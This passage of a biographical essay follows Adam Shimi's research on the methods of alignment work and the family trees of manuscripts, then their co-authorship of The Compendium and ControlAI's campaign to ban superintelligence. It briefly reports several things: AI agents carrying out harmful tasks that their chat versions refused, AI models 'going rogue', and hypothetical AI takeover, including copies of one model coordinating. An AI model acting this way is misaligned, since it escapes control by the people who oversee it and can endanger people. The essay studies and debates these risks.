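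Another commenter pointed out that some problems have no solution, such as finding a general formula in radicals for equations of the fifth degree. The commenter argued that a field that assumes its problem is solvable should have a few people trying to prove that it isn't. Shimi replied that they were very open to such arguments and sent the commenter a classic paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing.

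Productive mistakes and epistemological vigilance are in tension, because the first encourages patience with flawed proposals and the second was meant to make their flaws harder to ignore. Shimi's answer was that solving an easier problem is fine as long as it is on a path to solving the real one. It's often impossible to tell in advance whether it is, so in practice a lot depends on the taste of whoever is judging.

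### Methodological therapy

By September 2022, Conjecture's epistemology team consisted of Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. It had mostly produced essays, including one on different kinds of pluralism in research. Shimi then admitted that the team had failed to make clear, even to itself, how better models of knowledge would speed up alignment research in the 5 to 15 years that might be left.

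To find out, the team interviewed John Wentworth, Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Abram Demski, Steve Byrnes, people at Conjecture and the Refine participants. The interviewees most often named four activities as difficult and demanding: running experiments, formalizing intuitions, unifying scattered insights and proving theorems. The team thought none of these was strictly necessary, since scientists have sometimes managed without each of them. So perhaps researchers needed to see that they had other options more than they needed help with their proofs or experiments.

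Shimi used the term "cached methodology" for a method that someone follows out of habit, having forgotten that it was a choice. For example, a researcher who thinks experiments exist only to refute hypotheses may never run one just to explore. Methodological therapy meant talking with researchers to learn their aims and habits, then showing them how earlier scientists had reached similar aims by other means. The model was again Bachelard, who thought science advances when people expose and reshape such habits. Einstein, for instance, had to question what everybody took for granted about simultaneity.

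One reader replied that every historical case Shimi gave used at least one of the four activities, so the cases could equally well be evidence of how important those activities are. The objection is fair, because a scientist who managed without proofs but ran many experiments doesn't show that both are optional. Another reader warned that a researcher's other habits will have adapted to the old method, so replacing it will usually make something worse. They suggested experimenting on newcomers, who have less to lose. Shimi preferred established researchers because their past work makes it easier to judge whether the therapy helps, and said the therapy would begin by revealing habits and offering alternatives, long before replacing anything.

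The team planned a trial with Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the Refine participants. When Shimi described the plan, the team had no example yet of a researcher whose work had improved. The team argued that even partial answers would help because big advances in science often come from small changes of method, but this doesn't show that a three-person team can find the right change.

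In its retrospective of 23 November 2022, Conjecture concluded that its epistemological work so far had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it", but credited the team with clarifying much of the company's strategy. The standard was harsh, and Conjecture judged that most of its other work had made no meaningful progress on alignment either. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, commenting on the Alignment Forum version (Leahy, Black et al., 2022), broadly agreed that Conjecture hadn't yet reached the hard core of the problem. A day after the retrospective, in its post-mortem on Refine, Conjecture still put the team's work ahead of field-building.

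Other people picked up some of the ideas. One reader found Conjecture's abstraction useful for thinking but described it to others as "unbounded, uninterruptible optimization", because "atomic" only made them ask what it meant. A later proposal for limiting how hard an AI pursues its goal starts from almost exactly that phrase. In April 2022 another researcher, who had written about how to solve hard problems, welcomed Shimi's point about productive mistakes and considered rewording their own post. These examples suggest that people found the vocabulary helpful, but Shimi wanted more than that from epistemology, and none of the examples involves an alignment result that someone reached because of these ideas.

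### Methods as the subject

Shimi later renamed their Substack *For Methods*, a reference to *Against Method*, philosopher Paul Feyerabend's book arguing that no single method governs science. Shimi agreed that methods vary but believed that the variety had a structure. Shimi had realized that they were interested in the methods themselves, in cooking and sport as much as in physics. They would use epistemology only where it helped explain why a method works.

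The central idea of that explanation is the regularity, a structural feature of the world that makes a method of inquiry work. *A Methodologist's Apology*, an essay on the blog, traces it to Mark Wilson's book *Physics Avoidance* (2017). Wilson starts from the fact that solving most problems directly would take far more computation than any person or computer can manage. People solve them anyway by finding shortcuts, but a shortcut works only where the world has a structure that allows it. A cook, unlike a baker, can guess at quantities because most dishes turn out well over a wide range of proportions.

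If that's right, a method fails in a new field when the regularity behind it is missing there, so even brilliant physicists may get nowhere in the social sciences. The idea also explains why methods can fail when people use them without understanding them. In the eighteenth century the British navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice, but nobody knew about vitamin C, so people later switched to limes and sailors fell ill again. Shimi hoped that a full theory of regularities would let people design a suitable method for any new problem.

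The idea could become circular, because anyone can say of a failed method that the regularity must have been missing. To explain anything, Shimi has to identify the regularity separately from the method's success and show how its absence causes the failure. Their best attempt compares three fields that reconstruct family trees.

### Family trees of species, languages and manuscripts

Biologists reconstruct the descent of species, linguists the descent of languages, and textual critics the descent of handwritten copies of a lost original. All three fields depend on each thing coming from an earlier one with some changes, which Shimi calls the genealogical regularity. If two manuscripts share an odd mistake, their scribes probably copied it from a common ancestor. By comparing enough of these similarities, a scholar can draw the family tree and sometimes reconstruct the ancestor. Statistical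 methods work very well for species but much less well for manuscripts.

Shimi's explanation is that manuscripts lack a second regularity. In most species, similarities nearly always come from shared ancestry. Unrelated animals sometimes evolve the same feature, and microorganisms often exchange genes, but these are exceptions. Scribes, by contrast, constantly misspell the same words and skip the same lines independently of one another.

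An invented example shows how much damage this does. Suppose two later scribes copied each of two lost manuscripts, A and B, and both copies of A inherited its five distinctive errors. The text has 1,000 places that invite an obvious slip, and each later scribe slips at one in five of them. Any two of the four later copies will then share about 40 slips by coincidence (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2), give or take six or so. About a quarter of the time, a copy of A will have more errors in common with a given copy of B than with the other copy of A. If the scribes slipped at only one place in a hundred, two copies would share 0.1 slips on average, and the five inherited errors would clearly show which two came from A.

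More data of the same sort won't necessarily help, because it also brings more coincidences. Textual critics therefore discard the many trivial variants and build the tree from the few errors that two scribes are unlikely to make independently. Another of their rules is that the harder reading is more likely to be the original. Some medieval writers called lovers *filocapti*, a learned compound of Greek and Latin. If one manuscript has that word and another has the plain Italian for "captured by love", a scribe probably simplified the difficult word, since hardly any scribe would have made the opposite change. Editors can judge this because they know a lot about how scribes worked.

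Shimi was less sure about languages but guessed that they are closer to manuscripts, since the tree depends heavily on which words a linguist compares, and languages borrow words from their neighbours. The three fields also get different things from a finished tree. A textual critic tries to recover a manuscript that somebody wrote. A reconstructed ancestral language may combine forms from different centuries that nobody ever spoke together. Biologists mostly want to know how the species at the tips are related and seldom need to reconstruct the ancestors.

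This is a much better explanation than "the regularity was missing", because one can check how often scribes make the same mistake without first seeing whether the statistics fail. It also takes a great deal of expert knowledge. Shimi had written that textual critics understand the process of change far more precisely than biologists, but accepted the correction when a commenter replied that biologists have detailed models of how DNA mutates.

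Shimi admitted that the example weakens the practical case for studying methods. If small differences like these decide whether a method transfers, someone who wants to borrow one has to learn both fields in detail, and by then may not need a general theory. Shimi asked whether the study of methods could still be useful in practice and answered, "I don't know." They were still excited, because the world had turned out more interesting than their guess.

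Very little of this later writing concerns alignment. *A Methodologist's Apology* lists alignment with nutrition and failing institutions among the problems that people can't solve, with "next to no progress in ten years". The comparison of family trees is unrelated to alignment. Shimi's LessWrong profile still described an "Epistemologist specialized in the difficulties of alignment", while the posts listed there were about baking, Robert Caro's biographies and the type systems of programming languages. But Shimi treated the blog as personal writing and said they weren't studying methods full-time, so its subjects are a poor guide to what they thought alignment most needed.

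## The Compendium and the work at ControlAI

In October 2024 Shimi published *The Compendium* with Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti. *The Compendium* argues that the companies racing to build AGI are putting everyone at risk of extinction, and that the public and governments have to stop them. Leahy and Alfour co-founded Conjecture, and Miotti founded and runs ControlAI.

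Leahy, Alfour and colleagues wrote The Compendium for readers who know nothing about AI, to collect in one place arguments that people had mostly made before. They called it a living document and asked readers who disagreed to say where the argument failed to convince them. All five co-authors signed it, and one told a reader that they had different views on governance, so it would be a mistake to credit any particular passage to Shimi.

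### From today's AI to extinction

Leahy and colleagues begin their argument with how companies build AI. They say progress comes from brute force and is limited more by resources than by insight. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI*, an unsigned page that makes nearly the same case, adds that engineers grow a modern AI by training it on huge amounts of data and don't have to understand the result to make it work. A company can therefore keep improving its systems by buying more chips and electricity, even without new ideas.

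Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, so The Compendium argues that people should go by what they can observe, which is that AI keeps getting better at human tasks. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research. The authors expect it to then improve quickly into superintelligence, and later into something they compare to a god. Humans have wiped out many species without malice, and the authors expect such an AI to be just as indifferent to humans.

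Without a theory, nobody can prove that the trend will continue or that it will stop. But it has continued since 2024, and anyone who expects it to stop soon should have a reason.

On this account, companies race to build AGI because they believe that whoever builds it first will gain extreme power. ControlAI describes their leaders as utopians who cut corners on safety because they fear that the "wrong" people will build it first. Leahy and colleagues add that the companies undermine regulation and stoke conflict between nations to justify going faster.

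A reader on LessWrong found that one piece of evidence for this was misleading. *The Compendium* accused Anthropic of breaking its word by releasing Claude, because Anthropic had written that it generally didn't publish work that would speed up AI capabilities. In the full passage, Anthropic was referring to publishing research, and went on to explain that it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and began deploying it once the gap to other public models had narrowed. Anthropic may still have been racing, but the quotation doesn't show that it broke a promise.

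### What it says about alignment research

The part of *The Compendium* most relevant to Shimi's change of direction is its discussion of technical alignment research, where Leahy and colleagues conclude that current efforts are "not on track". They think living safely with superintelligence would take Nobel-level breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that resist scientific understanding, and they suspect there isn't enough time.

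They see the task as so large because they define it broadly. People would have to work out what they value, reconcile the values of different cultures and religions, and predict the consequences of an AI's actions, which would take better science in every technical field. ControlAI similarly calls alignment a harder version of making companies and governments serve citizens, which humanity already struggles to do.

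The authors criticize most of the existing methods:

- They call fine-tuning "whack-a-mole", because it teaches a model not to show bad behaviour and leaves the cause in place.
- They think companies can use interpretability research to race faster. Even a full understanding of a language model would leave much unexplained, just as solving neuroscience wouldn't explain how a company works.
- They put scalable oversight, which means helping people to supervise AI on work they can't easily judge themselves, in the whack-a-mole category too.
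- If AI did the alignment research, humans would still have to check it, like "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins".

Readers on LessWrong disputed nearly all of this. One asked what the whack-a-mole claim was based on, arguing that good behaviour does carry over to new situations. A researcher answered with three recent papers, which found that chat models' safety training carried over poorly to agents built from them. A model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful may still do it if it has the tools. Someone replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still refused 85% of the time. These results show that fine-tuning can leave large gaps, but not that it only ever hides a problem.

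Another reader rejected the preschooler analogy. They expected AI to improve gradually, so that smart scientists would review slightly smarter ones and could read all of their unfinished thinking. *The Compendium* allows for a jump from an AI about as smart as humanity to one beyond every scientific frontier within weeks or months, which would rule out that gradual improvement. The arguments in Shimi's 2022 essays on why alignment is hard also depended on whether people would have time to react.

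A reader suggested a better answer to the argument about values, which is that developers could align an AI to a constitution that, like a country's, has rules for settling conflicts and for amending itself. Nobody would then need to reconcile all human values in advance. Developers would still have to get the AI to follow the constitution, which is what most alignment research is about.

In 2022, Shimi argued for Refine on the grounds that existing alignment approaches fell short and the field needed more people with new ones. *The Compendium* also finds existing approaches inadequate, but it calls for stopping companies from building AGI, because new approaches are of little use if nobody has time to develop them. This argument puts governance first but doesn't make alignment research pointless. If a ban delayed AGI by several decades, researchers would still have to use that time to develop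 new approaches.

### Objections and replies

Several readers thought *The Compendium* was least developed on the points a sceptic would challenge most. One found no detailed argument that a godlike AI would cause extinction, apart from the comparison with a smarter species. Another pointed out that this comparison could also support the opposite conclusion, because humans created nature reserves and started trying to bring back the mammoth as they became more capable. One of the authors replied that they had heard this complaint from several people, much more often from very technical readers than from others, and were improving the section.

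*The Compendium* also relies on a general principle that powerful entities control weaker ones. A critic objected that armies could overthrow most governments and usually don't, even though no government can read or edit its generals' minds. Another commenter answered that a coup takes coordination, and that if an American general ordered troops to storm the Capitol, subordinates would report the order instead of following it. A third commenter thought a billion copies of an AI would face the same difficulty, but a fourth disagreed because copies of one model have almost the same values. I think the critic is right that the principle has exceptions. But armies are an exception largely because soldiers can refuse orders, and it's unclear whether copies of one AI would refuse each other.

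Some readers objected to the presentation. One thought the prologue's warning that evil triumphs if good people do nothing implied that AI developers were trying to cause harm. One author replied that the adversarial tone was deliberate, that the rest of the document was different, and that they were waiting to see whether it put people off. Another reader wanted the introduction to admit how crazy the claim would sound to a layperson. An author answered that such hedging makes writers sound more uncertain and defensive than they are.

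One reader also thought the suggested actions were too small. A document that calls AI the most important issue in the world, and then advises people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends, doesn't give a researcher much reason to quit their job. One of the authors agreed there was a gap. They had cut a section on how such steps would together prevent extinction, because they couldn't explain it clearly in time, and they wanted version 2 to include bigger projects.

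### The electricity error

*The Compendium* named electricity as the most likely near-term obstacle to bigger AI systems, and claimed that data centres training modern AIs use as much electricity in a year as up to 1,000 average American households. A commenter checked this figure against a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, like the one xAI had built in Memphis, which draws about 150 megawatts. An average American household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 1.23 kilowatts, so the cluster draws as much power as a little over 121,000 households.

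The commenter also suggested that the original figure would be roughly right if it meant the energy for a single training run. Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and 1,500 watts per chip, including the surrounding equipment, the run used about 41 million kilowatt-hours, or a year's electricity for 3,800 households. The original GPT-4 took about half as many operations. Its training used a year's electricity for between 900 and 1,700 households, depending on the chip and ignoring everything else in the data centre.

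That reading makes the number correct, but the argument still fails. A training run lasts only part of a year, and a cluster goes on drawing power after the run ends. The number of megawatts a company can get at one time could stop it from building a larger cluster. The mistake also weakened the authors' own point by making the obstacle look much smaller than it was. One of them promised to check the calculation and correct the number and the reasoning in the next minor version.

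The same chapter compared the estimated $43,000 cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with a cost of $20 in 2024, but the 2019 figure was for a model about twelve times larger. Training the larger model cost about $250 in 2024, so the price had fallen by a factor of about 170 instead of more than 2,000. An author accepted this correction too.

### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI is trying to get governments to do what *The Compendium* recommends. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (April 2026), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour set out ControlAI's plan for an international ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). They think the main obstacle is that most politicians have never heard anyone explain the extinction risk plainly. ControlAI therefore briefs lawmakers one at a time, then asks each to sign a public statement. Its staff count the signatures, and later the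 public declarations lawmakers make after a briefing, so that even a new graduate can tell whether the work is going well.

By then ControlAI had met lawmakers more than 300 times and collected 120 supporters, 110 of them in the United Kingdom. Miotti later put the number of supporters at more than 130. ControlAI also says it prompted two debates in the House of Lords. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and Parliament held several hearings on AI risks. Politicians risk little by supporting a statement, though, and those who did so after a briefing may have had other reasons.

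Legislation is better evidence of influence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, restrict the steps leading to it, and have the country start leading negotiations for an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill in Parliament, but as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out, bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for a ban. ControlAI wants such a ban, but it doesn't follow that ControlAI brought about Sanders' bill.

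ControlAI also supports the Kill Switch Act, an American bill meant to let the government intervene quickly when an AI system goes out of control. At least some lawmakers responded to a "warning shot" with a bill, as reported under the headline *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. This fits poorly with the argument in *The Compendium* that a warning shot wouldn't bring about coordination because people would dispute what it meant, though a bill is still a long way from the international coordination that *The Compendium* discussed.

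### Criticism of the campaign

In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of achieving a ban, and $500 million about 30%. In the discussion, a critic asked why the second figure was 30% and not 3% or 0.003%, given that a footnote attributes the probabilities mostly to "gut feeling". A defender answered that people on LessWrong give gut-level probabilities all the time, which is true, though few of them attach a budget.

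With $50 million, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, and it thinks they could in principle meet all 535 members within three to six months. In the previous five months, roughly one employee had met 18 members, or 3.6 a month. At that rate, 18 people would need a little over eight months, so each would have to work between 1.4 and 2.8 times as fast to meet the target. Miotti expects later hires to do at least as well as the first, because the briefing improves every week and each supporter makes the next one easier to win. But progress may slow if the members most willing to meet were the first to agree.

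A larger difficulty is that ControlAI gives priority to the G7, which excludes China. It chose the G7 as the most powerful countries it is confident that people can influence democratically. If a ban needed only the United States and China, and their decisions were independent, each would need about a 32% chance of agreeing for the ban to have a 10% chance. In practice, each would be more likely to agree if the other did. ControlAI also argues that no country gains from extinction, but that argument only helps once both governments believe in the risk.

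One critic traced their disagreement with the plan to the difference between mistake theory, which blames bad policy on misunderstanding, and conflict theory, which blames it on clashing interests. ControlAI's plan relies heavily on mistake theory. Miotti's own figures show a good deal of conflict, since lobbyists in Washington received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Miotti replied that the estimate already allowed for more lobbying as companies get closer to superintelligence. Readers of *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* worried that advocates might arrive with talking points and ignore what a lawmaker can do. One of them, who had worked in policy, thought this likely.

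The harshest charge was that ControlAI's leaders had been consistently deceptive and had deliberately blurred extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti answered with a list of public statements about extinction going back to 2023, pointed to the group's homepage, and asked for specific examples. The list is good evidence that ControlAI doesn't hide its views. It doesn't fully answer the charge of blurring, because a group can talk openly about extinction and still mix it with other issues elsewhere, but that charge is hard to rebut without specific examples.

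### Shimi's role and the missing explanation

ControlAI's *About Us* page lists Shimi as one of two policy researchers on a team of nine. The list leaves out Leahy, who now directs ControlAI's work in the United States, so it is incomplete or out of date. Searches found nothing published by ControlAI under Shimi's name. Shimi may have contributed to unsigned work such as *The Race to AGI*, but its resemblance to *The Compendium*, which has five authors, isn't evidence of that.

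Searches have also found no account by Shimi of why they moved to advocacy. Shimi's forum profile still listed them as working at Conjecture and running Refine long after Refine had ended. In comments on the forum, Shimi praised the biographer Robert Caro for explaining in detail how political campaigns, the press and the US Senate work, and recommended a book that studies the civil rights movement as a military campaign. Shimi was discussing how to write good history, though these subjects are also useful to someone in advocacy.

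Other people were making similar moves. One LessWrong reader of *The Compendium* could think of about ten junior or mid-career people who had left technical research in the previous year to help policymakers understand AI, and thought they were probably having far more impact than before. Shimi may have reasoned the same way, or just followed colleagues from Conjecture.
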